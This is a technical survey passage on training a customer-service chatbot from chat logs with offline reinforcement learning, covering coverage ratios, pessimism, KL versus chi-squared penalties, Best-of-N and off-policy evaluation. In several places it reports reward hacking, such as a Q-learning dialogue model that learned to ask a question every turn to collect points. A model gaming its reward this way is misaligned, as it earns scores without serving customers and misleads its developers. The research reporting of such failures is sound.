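The shop's unsolved chats record many human failures, such as impatience and wrong diagnoses. A language model can fail in ways that staff seldom do, for example by inventing a refund policy or asking a question the customer has just answered. The logs contain few examples of these failures, so a value function trained on them may not learn to give such text a low score.

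Stoianov and colleagues had professional assessors review 674 answers from AI agents, and derived 14 checks from the errors the assessors found. These errors included confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, and leaving out when a bonus would be paid. Ten of the checks flagged the trained model in more than 5% of dialogues and significantly more often than they flagged human staff, so the staff's chats would have been a poor source for these checks.

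Failed attempts can be very useful training data when they start from the right states. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared imitation with value learning on a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and grasp an object. The imitation method trained on 5,000 successful attempts by a scripted program. The value-learning method, conservative Q-learning, trained on 5,000 attempts by a noisier version of the program, many of which failed. On three versions of the task, imitation succeeded 15%, 17% and 33% of the time, while value learning succeeded 86%, 90% and 92%.

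The equivalent in text would be a chat that goes well until one plausible but bad message. Training the value function requires mistakes like this, which would come from a nearly competent writer rather than from random typing.

### Rewards added afterwards

Unlike a game, a text has no built-in score, so someone has to add a reward, usually from votes, a classifier or a later event. Snell and colleagues used 4 million Reddit comments and tried different rewards. One gave 10 points to comments with positive votes and 0 to those with negative votes. Another used a toxicity filter to give −10 to toxic comments, −5 to moderately toxic ones and 0 to the rest. Votes depend partly on who saw the comment, so similar comments can receive different rewards.

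Random labeling errors mainly increase the amount of data needed. If the shop mislabels 10% of its solved chats and 10% of its unsolved ones, a true gap of 30 percentage points between two replies shrinks to 24, but the better reply still scores higher. Errors that depend on a reply's wording are worse. If the shop counts a chat as solved whenever the customer leaves without complaining, replies that make customers give up will get the same reward as replies that solve the problem.

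Because a closed conversation may not be a solved one, Stoianov and colleagues also tracked the share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which was 28.9% with the new agent and 34.1% with the old bot. They tested another version whose reward included similarity to the staff's answer templates. Excluding ties, this version scored higher on similarity than the final version in 74% of comparisons, but in live use it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, against 84.4% for the final version.

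A reward can also be accurate but leave out something important. Snell and colleagues trained a generator on Reddit votes, and it averaged −5 on the toxicity scale, worse than the −3.5 of a model that only imitated the comments.

Developers can guard against such problems by keeping people involved. For OlaMind, the customer-service model in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), people checked the automatic ratings against human judgments to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the intended quality. People also audit its live conversations every day.

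### When value learning can still beat imitation

Kumar, Hong and colleagues asked under what conditions offline reinforcement learning does better than imitation, also known as behavioural cloning. If the data come from a perfect expert and the task has no special structure, they prove that it cannot be relied on to do better. For any learning method, there is a task on which the expected shortfall from the best policy is at least of the order

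$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,H}{N}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $H$ is the effective length of the task and $N$ is the amount of data. Imitation already comes close to this limit. The remaining loss comes from situations outside the data, where both methods have to guess. The number of possible prefixes is so large that the formula promises nothing useful for text, and the theory does not cover networks that generalize between states. But the paper also identifies conditions that favour value learning, and these can be checked against the shop's chats.

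The total reward must stay within a fixed limit, however long the task is. The shop meets this condition because each chat gets a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end.

It also helps if only a few states are critical, so that in most states many actions are nearly as good as the best one. A robot, for example, can approach an object from many directions but must grip it carefully. Chats seem similar, since a greeting can take many forms, while advice to erase the router's settings is hard to undo. But the formal result allows only about one critical token in a 200-token chat. It also assumes that every possible action appears several times in every state, which is far from true of any text corpus.

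Value learning can benefit from noisy data if the choices that the best policy makes regularly appear often enough in the dataset. Logs from the shop's uneven staff may meet this condition for common openings, but not for the middle of a long chat, where each prefix occurs once. Kumar, Hong and colleagues suggest running an imitation policy and adding its attempts, good and bad, to the data. For a chatbot, someone would have to answer its messages and score the results, so the shop would no longer be learning from its old logs alone.

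Repeated rounds of value estimation and improvement can also beat a single round when good actions are rare in the data and parts of different attempts can be combined. The improvement step in this result has the same exponential form as the steering rule. In text, the extra rounds help only if the network detects that two different prefixes leave the customer in the same position.

The experiments used robots, mazes and Atari games, and the only human data came from demonstrations with a simulated robot hand. With careful tuning, value learning scored 78% at hammering a nail, compared with 71% for imitation, but imitation scored 86% at opening a door, compared with 79% for value learning. The two were about equal at twirling a pen, and both failed to move a ball. The margins of error overlap in every comparison. Without the tuning, value learning had lower average scores on all three tasks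 that either method could do.

Snell and colleagues compared value learning with imitation, training both on questions that people had asked about pictures. Models received a penalty of 1 for each turn before a model could identify the right picture. The people were already good at this, and value learning scored −5.21 against −5.25 for imitation. When the researchers added a penalty for questions that drew a "yes" or "no", value learning scored −5.57 and imitation scored −10.85. A second model answered the questions in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would have responded.

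Value learning helped most when the reward differed from what the original writers were trying to do. If the shop's staff already worked hard to solve problems, rewarding solutions may improve little on imitation. Rewarding a goal the staff did not pursue, such as solving problems in fewer messages, may help more, as long as enough of them sometimes achieved it by chance.

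## How much text must a dataset cover before its values can be trusted?

A dataset gives good evidence about a policy only if it contains enough of the text that the policy would write. Researchers measure this with a coverage ratio, which compares how often the policy produces a piece of text with how often the dataset's writers do:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is what follows, $\pi$ is the policy under study and $\mu$ is the behaviour policy. If a steered generator would ask about the lights in 30% of router chats and the staff asked in 3%, the ratio is 10. The logs then contain a tenth as many examples of that question as they would if the generator had written them. If the staff never asked, the ratio is infinite.

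A policy can write many different texts, so theorists summarize the ratios in one number, either the largest or the average over the text that the policy writes:

$$C_{\max}(\pi) = \max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a policy gives a strange reply in 1% of chats and the staff gave it in 0.01%. The largest ratio of the policy's rate to the staff's is 100, but the average over the policy's replies is about 2, because its other replies are ordinary ones with a ratio near 1.

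The ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The customer's words cancel out, because customers respond to a given prefix in the same way whoever wrote it. Suppose that at some point the staff choose each of two words half the time, and the policy picks one of them 55% of the time. The ratio for that word is 1.1. A reply with the favoured word at each of 200 such points has a ratio of $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million.

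The average ratio grows much more slowly, by a factor of 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01 per token, and reaches about 7 over 200 tokens. But this growth is also exponential. If the policy picks its favoured word slightly more than 61% of the time, the average ratio is 1.05 per token and about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

### Every policy, or one good policy

Many older guarantees require the ratio to stay below a fixed limit for every possible policy. Text cannot meet this condition. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, the staff must give at least one token a probability of 1 in 20,000 or less, and one possible policy always types that token. The largest ratio is therefore at least 20,000 after one token and 400 million after two.

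A weaker condition applies the limit to only one good policy. The shop's staff would need to write that policy's replies reasonably often, but they would not need to try every bad reply. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call guarantees based on this condition the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning. A method with such a guarantee does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. It may still fall far short of the best policy if the staff never wrote anything like that policy's replies.

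### Why good features are not enough

The shop cannot cover long texts exactly, so it must rely on a network that generalizes from similar text. The last layer of such a network typically represents each prefix and token as a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and computes the value as a weighted sum of them. Ideally, the logs would only need to cover these features.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this is not enough. They made two generous assumptions. The features can express the values of every policy exactly, and the data vary as evenly as possible across all $d$ features. In a task with one step, ordinary regression then finds the values from a modest amount of data. In a task with $H$ steps, every method can need a number of samples of the order of

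$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

just to estimate one policy's value to within a constant error. With 8 features and 20 steps, that is about a trillion.

At each step, the proof adds a hidden state that never appears in the data. Its features are the sum of the features of $d/2$ ordinary states, divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. If each ordinary state has value $v$, the hidden state has value $\sqrt{d/2} \times v$. One of the two actions leads from every ordinary state to the next step's hidden state, so values grow by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ with each step back from the end.

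With 8 features, the values double at each step, so over 10 steps a difference of about 0.001 in the average final reward becomes a difference of 1 in the value at the start. The final rewards in the data are +1 or −1 with almost equal probability, and detecting a shift of 0.001 in their average takes about a million samples.

Wang and colleagues also analysed bootstrapping with linear regression. Their upper bound on its error includes the product of the distribution shifts at every step, so a factor of 1.1 per step again multiplies to 190 million over 200 steps.

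The proof does not match the shop's logs exactly, because it assumes data made up of separate steps, while the shop has whole chats that include the text following a logged token. Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for data produced by a single policy, but under a weaker assumption about which values the features can express. With such data, the shop can always estimate the value of its staff's own behaviour by averaging outcomes, so the difficulty lies in estimating the value of a different policy.

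### Why good coverage is not enough either

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that states missing from the data do not explain that result. In the paper's example, the data cover every policy, with a ratio of at most 16, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. Any method can still need at least the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, which is about 100,000 samples for $10^{15}$ states.

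In their construction, the learner makes one choice that matters. A safe option is worth 0.375, leaving discounting aside. A risky option leads to one of many intermediate states and then to outcome X, worth 1, or outcome Y, worth 0. The data sample all the intermediate states equally, including some that the risky option can never reach. Those states lead to Y or to a further outcome, Z, whose reward is missing from the data. The learner has to work out which of two worlds it is in:

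| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that the risky option can reach | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 75% | 50% |
| Outcomes in the data (X, Y, Z) | 12.5%, 50%, 37.5% | 12.5%, 50%, 37.5% |
| True value of the risky option | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Better choice | Safe | Risky |

Both worlds produce the same mixture of outcomes. The learner could distinguish them by comparing what follows the same intermediate state on repeated visits, but with enough states it almost never sees one twice. The same is true of prefixes in the middle of a long chat.

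Because data that include unreachable states may seem artificial, Foster and colleagues proved a second bound for data that real policies produced. The number of samples needed then grows either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the length of the task.

### What changes when each step adds a token

Foster and colleagues' proof requires transitions that involve chance. If each action always leads to the same next state, a known method that minimizes errors in the Bellman equation can learn efficiently, provided that the data cover every policy and one candidate value function is correct. Appending a given token to a text always produces the same next state, so the proof doesn't apply when the task is to write a single reply. It can apply when the task is a conversation with a customer whose answers are unpredictable. Even for single replies, the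 method's guarantee doesn't hold, because no corpus covers every policy.

Wang and colleagues' main construction has deterministic transitions and random rewards. Text generation also has deterministic transitions, because each step appends the chosen token to the text, so this property does not rule out the growth in error that they describe.

Text also lacks an advantage of mazes, where the data can cover every junction well without covering every route. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, used this to ask whether a learner needs a score for every step or only one for the outcome. They fitted a reward for each step to the total scores of $n$ logged attempts, and bounded the error in a policy's estimated return:

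$$\big|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the policy's true expected return, $\hat{J}$ is its return under the fitted rewards, $H$ is the number of steps, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest coverage ratio for any single state and action. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome scores need at most a polynomial factor more data than step-by-step scores, so the factor grows no faster than a power of the length.

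In many tasks, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is exponentially smaller than the ratio for whole attempts, because it combines all the routes through a state. With text, only one route leads to each prefix, and the last prefix plus the last token is the entire text, so the two ratios are equal. Scoring every message might save the shop some data, but the coverage ratio would still grow exponentially.

The shop therefore needs a network that recognizes when two differently worded chats have reached the same point. Completeness, a stronger condition than having good features, is sufficient for this, while good features alone are not. Completeness means that applying one round of bootstrapping to any value function the network can represent gives another function the network can represent. Wang and colleagues note that a polynomial amount of data is enough when completeness holds and the data covers the features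 evenly. But Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to those the network can represent can break completeness, so a more flexible network does not necessarily satisfy it.

### Lowering values where the data are thin

Pessimism makes it possible to learn from data that cover one good policy. Suppose the staff used one opening in 1,000 chats and solved 70% of them. They also tried 50 other openings twice each, and each of these has a true success rate of 50%. Each has a one-in-four chance of succeeding both times, so at least one will almost certainly have a perfect record. Without pessimism, a learner that picks the highest average will choose one of these openings and solve only 50% of its chats.

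A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin from each estimated value, and the margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. With a margin of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an opening tried $N$ times, the common opening scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67. An opening that was tried twice and succeeded both times scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, so the learner correctly chooses the common one.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, generalized this to tasks with many steps. They split the gap in performance between a learned policy and the best policy into three parts. Spurious correlation is the error from choosing actions whose estimated values are too high by chance. Intrinsic uncertainty comes from having too little data on the best policy's actions. Optimization error arises when the learner fails to choose the action with the highest estimated value.

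Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates values by bootstrapping, subtracts a margin $\Gamma$, and chooses the action with the highest result. If $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the lowered values never exceed what the true rewards and next-step values justify. Spurious correlation then no longer adds to the shortfall, and the choice of the highest value removes optimization error. What remains satisfies

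$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be too low by $\Gamma$ before the algorithm subtracts $\Gamma$ again. The average runs only over text that the best policy would write, so thousands of badly estimated nonsense tokens add nothing to the bound.

Jin and colleagues derived a suitable margin for tasks in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their assumption is stronger than Wang and colleagues', so the two results are compatible. In these tasks, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the text. But if the staff seldom wrote what the best policy would write, the margins for that policy's choices are large and the guarantee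 is weak.

For a large language model, nobody can simply count how often similar text occurred in the dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues suggest that measuring uncertainty efficiently may be the greatest barrier to using pessimism in language models. Conservative Q-learning avoids computing an explicit margin.

Pessimism also does not correct for facts that the staff knew but the logs omit. Jin and colleagues assume that an action's results depend only on the recorded state and action. That assumption fails here because only the shop's staff can see the status page. "Please wait" appears in thousands of successful chats, so its margin is tiny and its value stays inflated.

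### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Since margins are hard to compute, developers often use a KL penalty to keep the new policy near a reference model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues asked whether the penalty controls the right quantity. They treated a whole response as one action and assumed that all the responses in the data came from the reference model.

Suppose $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error of the estimated rewards on the reference model's text. The average error on text from a new policy $\pi$ satisfies

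$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\hat{r} - r|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat{r} - r|\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the average coverage ratio, with the reference model in the role of the behaviour policy. The equality reweights text from the reference model so that it represents the new policy, and the inequality is the standard one of Cauchy and Schwarz. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the coverage ratio is 17,000, the limit on the average error is 1.3, which exceeds the shop's entire reward scale.

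A penalty on $C(\pi)$ therefore limits how much errors on familiar text can distort the new policy. This is a chi-squared penalty, since the chi-squared divergence equals $C(\pi)$ up to a constant shift and scale. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio instead. If a policy puts 1% of its probability on a text that it makes 1,000 times more likely, that text adds 10 to $C(\pi)$ but only 0.07 to the KL divergence.

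The two penalties lead to different policies. With penalty weight $\lambda$, they are

$$\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat{r}(y)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi_{\chi^2}(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(y) - c}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The KL solution has the form of the steering rule, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, it can make a response up to about 22,000 times more likely. The chi-squared solution can multiply its probability by only about 11.

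Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four responses. Two of them are rare, and the learner knows that one is excellent and the other worthless. With 100 pairs of responses in the data, there is about a one-in-seven chance that neither rare response appears, and the learner may then guess wrongly which is which. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a wrong guess gives these probabilities:

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
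|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 97% |
| Common and worthless | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Rare and excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Rare and worthless | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.26** | **0.20** | **0.48** |

The policy with the KL penalty does worse than the reference model it started from. A larger penalty weight helps, but even at the best weight the policy's average reward is about 0.42, compared with 0.49 for the chi-squared penalty. Reaching either figure requires knowing the best weight, which a learner with only the dataset does not know.

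Huang, Zhan and colleagues applied the idea by changing one term in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They tested both versions on summarizing Reddit posts, using a model with about 1 billion parameters. The training data contained summaries written mostly by language models and compared by people. GPT-4o judged the summaries that the trained models produced.

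The chi-squared penalty mainly protected against training for too many passes or with too small a penalty weight. With a common penalty weight and one pass through the data, the chi-squared version won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and ordinary DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the chi-squared version won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With a tenth of the penalty weight and one pass, they won 50.6% and 14.7%.

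The theory has two limitations when applied to the shop. It treats a whole response as one action, so its coverage ratio includes the growth with response length without showing it separately. It also assumes that the reference model wrote the data, but the shop's staff wrote its data, and its base generator only approximates their writing.

### Choosing among many drafts

A year later, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applied the same ideas to a fixed model. In Best-of-N, the model writes $N$ complete responses, and a reward model trained to predict quality picks the one with the highest score, with no human-written text among the options.

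They first proved that no method, however much computation it uses, can avoid the cost of poor coverage. For any coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that the model's own probabilities allow, there are cases in which the shortfall from a policy with that coverage is at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is again the mean squared error of the estimated rewards. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the shortfall is 0.125. A reward model can be accurate on typical responses and still be of limited use for finding much better ones.

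Best-of-N can do considerably worse than this limit. Its guaranteed shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

leaving out logarithms and the scale of the rewards. More drafts make it likelier that a good response is among them, which shrinks $C/N$. They also make it likelier that one draft has a badly inflated score, which raises $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. Raising $\beta$ in steering involves the same trade-off.

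Huang, Block and colleagues instead sample from the chi-squared solution. Their algorithm scores $N$ drafts to find the cut-off $c$, then accepts each draft with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $c$. The amount of computation and the strength of the penalty can then be set separately, and the guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows. With the right penalty weight, the shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

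The test used school mathematics problems, a small language model called Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 drafts. With the smallest of four reward models, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, a gain within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant, even though the pessimistic method used the best of several penalty weights.

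The authors suspect that the tasks were too favourable to Best-of-N, because each answer was simply right or wrong. On such tasks, a policy that chooses evenly among the correct answers has equal largest and average coverage ratios, and theory predicts that a well-chosen $N$ works almost as well as pessimism. The shop's rewards are also 0 or 1, but the same reply can succeed with one customer and fail with another, so its replies have success rates between 0 and 1.

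### Judging a new policy from old logs

Before the shop lets a steered generator talk to customers, it would like to estimate how many problems the generator would solve. This is off-policy evaluation. The standard tool is an importance weight, which is the coverage ratio of a logged text:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i$$

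The estimate multiplies each chat's return $R_i$ by its weight, so chats that the new policy would produce more often than the staff would count for more. The estimate is right on average if the staff's probabilities are known and the staff had some chance of writing anything the new policy might write.

In an example set of 100 router chats, the staff typed "Have" in 60 and solved 30 of those, and typed "Which" in 40 and solved 32 of those. A new policy types "Have" 25% of the time and "Which" 75%, then lets the staff finish. The weights are 0.25/0.60 ≈ 0.42 and 0.75/0.40 ≈ 1.88. With unrounded weights, the estimate is (30 × 0.25/0.60 + 32 × 0.75/0.40)/100 = 0.725, the same as averaging the success rates of 50% and 80% in the new policy's proportions.

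This works well for one decision but badly for 200. A common rule of thumb is that the number of equally informative unweighted chats is the number of logged chats divided by the mean squared weight. The mean squared weight over the logs equals the average coverage ratio $C(\pi)$. A ratio of 1.05 per token compounds to about 17,000 over 200 tokens, so a million logged chats would be about as informative as 58 unweighted ones. Nearly all the weights would be close to zero, and the estimate would depend on a few huge ones.

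The shop also has to use the base generator's probabilities in place of the staff's. If these are 1% too low at every token, the weight of a 200-token reply is too high by a factor of about 7. Wang and colleagues note that avoiding the exponential growth in variance requires substantial assumptions about the functions the method uses to generalize.

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) introduced one such method, ENIGMA, to predict the scores that people would give a dialogue system. It uses a small set of conversations collected in advance, so nobody has to talk to the system during the evaluation. It needs neither a simulated human nor the probabilities that the policies behind those conversations assigned to their replies, which removes two obstacles the shop would face. Its estimates correlated with human scores significantly better than those of earlier automatic methods.

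A strong correlation means that a method ranks systems much as people do. A predicted success rate of 72% could still be wrong, and the shop would need an accurate rate to compare a generator with its staff. A method that works without the staff's probabilities also still lacks outcomes for replies the staff never wrote.

The shop can get more reliable estimates by testing smaller changes. If the new policy differs from the staff at only 10 of the 200 tokens, the other 190 weights are exactly 1, and the mean squared weight for a whole chat falls from 17,000 to about 1.6. A million logged chats would then give an estimate about as precise as 600,000 chats written by the new policy. If the shop also assigns a few of those choices at random and records the probabilities, it will know the weights exactly.

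## Does it help to keep the generator close to human-like text?

Learned values are least reliable on text unlike the training data, so one precaution is to keep the generator from writing such text. One approach penalizes the generator for any divergence from a language model trained on human writing. Another has that language model write several complete replies and uses the value function only to choose among them.

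### A cost for unlikely words

Jaques and colleagues took the first approach in 2019, with a method they named Way Off-Policy. It maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p$ is a reference language model and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, since a larger $c$ gives the reward less weight. Taking logarithms splits the penalty into one charge per token. The reward at each step becomes

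$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The term $\log p$ penalizes tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a penalty of 6.9. The term $-\log \pi$ rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several tokens, which counters the tendency of dialogue models to collapse into a few dull replies.

To see what this does to bootstrapping, let $q(a)$ be the scaled reward expected from token $a$ onwards, after subtracting any later penalties. The best policy at a prefix maximizes

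$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[q(a) + \log p(a) - \log \pi(a)\big]$$

The solution is $\pi(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{q(a)}$, which is the steering rule with $\beta = 1/c$. The maximum itself works out at $\log \sum_a p(a)\,e^{q(a)}$. Jaques and colleagues write $\Psi$ for $q + \log p$, so the training target is

$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} \exp \Psi(s',a')$$

This backup is soft because it replaces the hard maximum of Q-learning with the logarithm of a sum. A token influences the target only to the extent that it is likely under the reference model.

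In the earlier router example, Q-learning passes back the mistaken value of 0.9 for "Invoice" instead of the correct 0.6 for "Restart". If the reference model gives "Restart" a probability of 99.9% and "Invoice" 0.1%, and $c$ is 0.1, the soft backup passes back 0.602, after conversion to the shop's reward scale. It would pass back 0.71 if "Invoice" had a probability of 10%, or 0.76 if "Invoice" stayed at 0.1% but $c$ were only 0.02. A strong penalty therefore blocks errors about very unlikely tokens, but reduces errors about plausible ones much less.

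Jaques and colleagues set $c$ to 2 and the discount factor to 0.5. The low discount factor itself strongly limits how much error can accumulate. If each backup adds an error of at most 0.01, the discounted total can't exceed 0.02, however long the text. But the low discount factor also leaves little training signal for planning ahead, since a reward ten tokens away counts for about a thousandth of its full value.

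The method also lowers uncertain value estimates. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, so repeated passes over the same text give slightly different values. Jaques and colleagues ran five passes and used the lowest value. If the values are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The estimate for a familiar token with a standard deviation of 0.02 would fall by about 0.02, and the estimate for an unfamiliar token with a standard deviation of 0.2 would fall by about 0.23.

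The usual alternative is to train two independent pairs of networks and use the lower estimate. That takes more memory, and it is unclear how independent the networks would be if they all started from the same language model. The five passes are not independent either, because they share the same trained weights, so they can agree closely on a wrong value. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same technique in a value function for judging and improving dialogue systems.

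### Two rounds of human ratings

The 2019 test used the 14,232 logged exchanges in which more than 40 chatbots wrote the replies. These chatbots had learned from film dialogue and Reddit conversations, so human writing still shaped the reference model. Ninety new raters chatted with the trained models for at least three turns and gave 718 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, so totals could range from 5 to 35.

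The comparison included plain Q-learning and a discrete version of batch-constrained Q-learning, the method that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had proposed for robots. In the discrete version, the reference model samples some tokens at each step and the generator uses the one with the highest value.

Jaques and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with their larger, filtered set of 45,179 exchanges. This time 80 raters gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each model. The 2020 paper also reports how the starting models scored before any reinforcement learning, including the one from the 2019 test:

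| Model | Total rating, 2019 test | Total rating, 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Plain Q-learning, lowest of five dropout passes | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Discrete batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| KL penalty, ordinary backup | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL penalty, soft backup | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The margins of error are about 1 to 2 points, and the two tests used different starting models. As a group, the penalized models did significantly better than the other offline methods in both tests. Neither the dropout passes on their own nor the choice of backup made a clear difference.

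Plain Q-learning failed partly by exploiting its reward. The 2019 reward included half a point each for a question word and a question mark. The model learned to ask a question every turn and to fill each message to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Its value estimates were correct here, since questions did earn the reward. The KL penalty kept the other models closer to ordinary English, and they became more polite and cheerful instead. A KL penalty can therefore limit the damage from a badly designed reward as well as from badly estimated values.

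Restricting a generator to plausible words is not enough to make its text fluent. The batch-constrained model used only tokens proposed by the reference model, yet it scored just 1.87 out of 7 for fluency in 2019. Jaques and colleagues explain that its network drifted away from the reference model during training, until its value estimates for ordinary language became unrealistic and it chose badly among the proposals. They also had to leave out the original method's small adjustments to each action, which are impossible with words.

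In both tests, people rated every trained model lower than the model it had started from. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the penalized models drew better reactions from people than the starting model did, but no better quality ratings. The ratings in the table are 4 to 5 points lower. In the 2020 test, the combined measure of human reactions, which the training rewarded, rose from −0.04 to 0.25 standard deviations with the soft backup, while the total rating fell from 16.03 to 11.30.

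Jaques and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good, and in 2020 they also pointed to repetition. Diversity ratings fell from 4.05 for the starting model to 2.65 and 2.30 for the two penalized models, perhaps because the limited data had taught them a narrow range of rewarding replies. A penalized model rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.48, within the margin of error of the starting model. This supports repetition as an explanation, but the model only avoided the losses from the other training and showed no clear gain over the starting model.

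These results may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the reward weights and stopping points for the 2020 models by chatting with the models, which a team working only from its logs could not do.

The algorithm outperformed imitation, plain Q-learning and the program that generated its data on an easier problem, a simulated pole-balancing task. That task has two actions and an exact reward, whereas the dialogue models chose among 20,000 tokens and were trained to maximize rough measures of enjoyment.

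The dialogue tests also show why "close to human-like text" is an ambiguous goal. A value is trustworthy when the logs contain similar text, but a fluent English sentence may be nothing like what those 40 chatbots wrote. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues tried a reference model that averaged the chatbots' probabilities, which brought it nearer to the behaviour policy. Its total of 14.44 was about the same as the single reference model's 14.67. The shop's base generator would start closer to the logged text, because it learns from the same chats as the value function.

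Snell and colleagues later adapted the penalized method to questions that people had asked about pictures. With the reward that discouraged questions leading to "yes" or "no", it scored −10.05, compared with −10.85 for plain imitation and −7.48 for imitating only a filtered selection of the dialogues. The penalized method was therefore safe here, but even at its best settings it improved only slightly on plain imitation.

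### Letting the language model write the whole reply

A value function that only ranks finished replies can't be used to build a sentence from words whose value it overestimates. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to haggling, using conversations in which people played buyer and seller over 6,682 real Craigslist advertisements. The program plays the seller and receives a reward of 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

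A version of GPT-2 trained on the negotiations writes five candidate replies, with a placeholder wherever a price belongs. The program also draws five candidate prices. A small network estimates the value of each of the 25 combinations, and the program samples one with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Always using the highest-valued combination made the replies too similar.

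The value function learns by bootstrapping, but its target takes the maximum only over replies that the language model has written. During training, the candidate prices lie between 70% and 100% of the previous offer, roughly the range that human sellers used. The network still extrapolates because it must value replies that nobody sent, but it never has to value the trillions of strings that people would not write.

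Verma and colleagues tested three versions. One used only this restriction. Another added conservative Q-learning to lower the values of generated replies. The last kept price offers close to a simple model of the offers in the data. Each version negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers:

| Seller | Deals accepted | Average revenue as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
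| Ranking with conservative Q-learning | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| Ranking with prices kept near the data | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Language model alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
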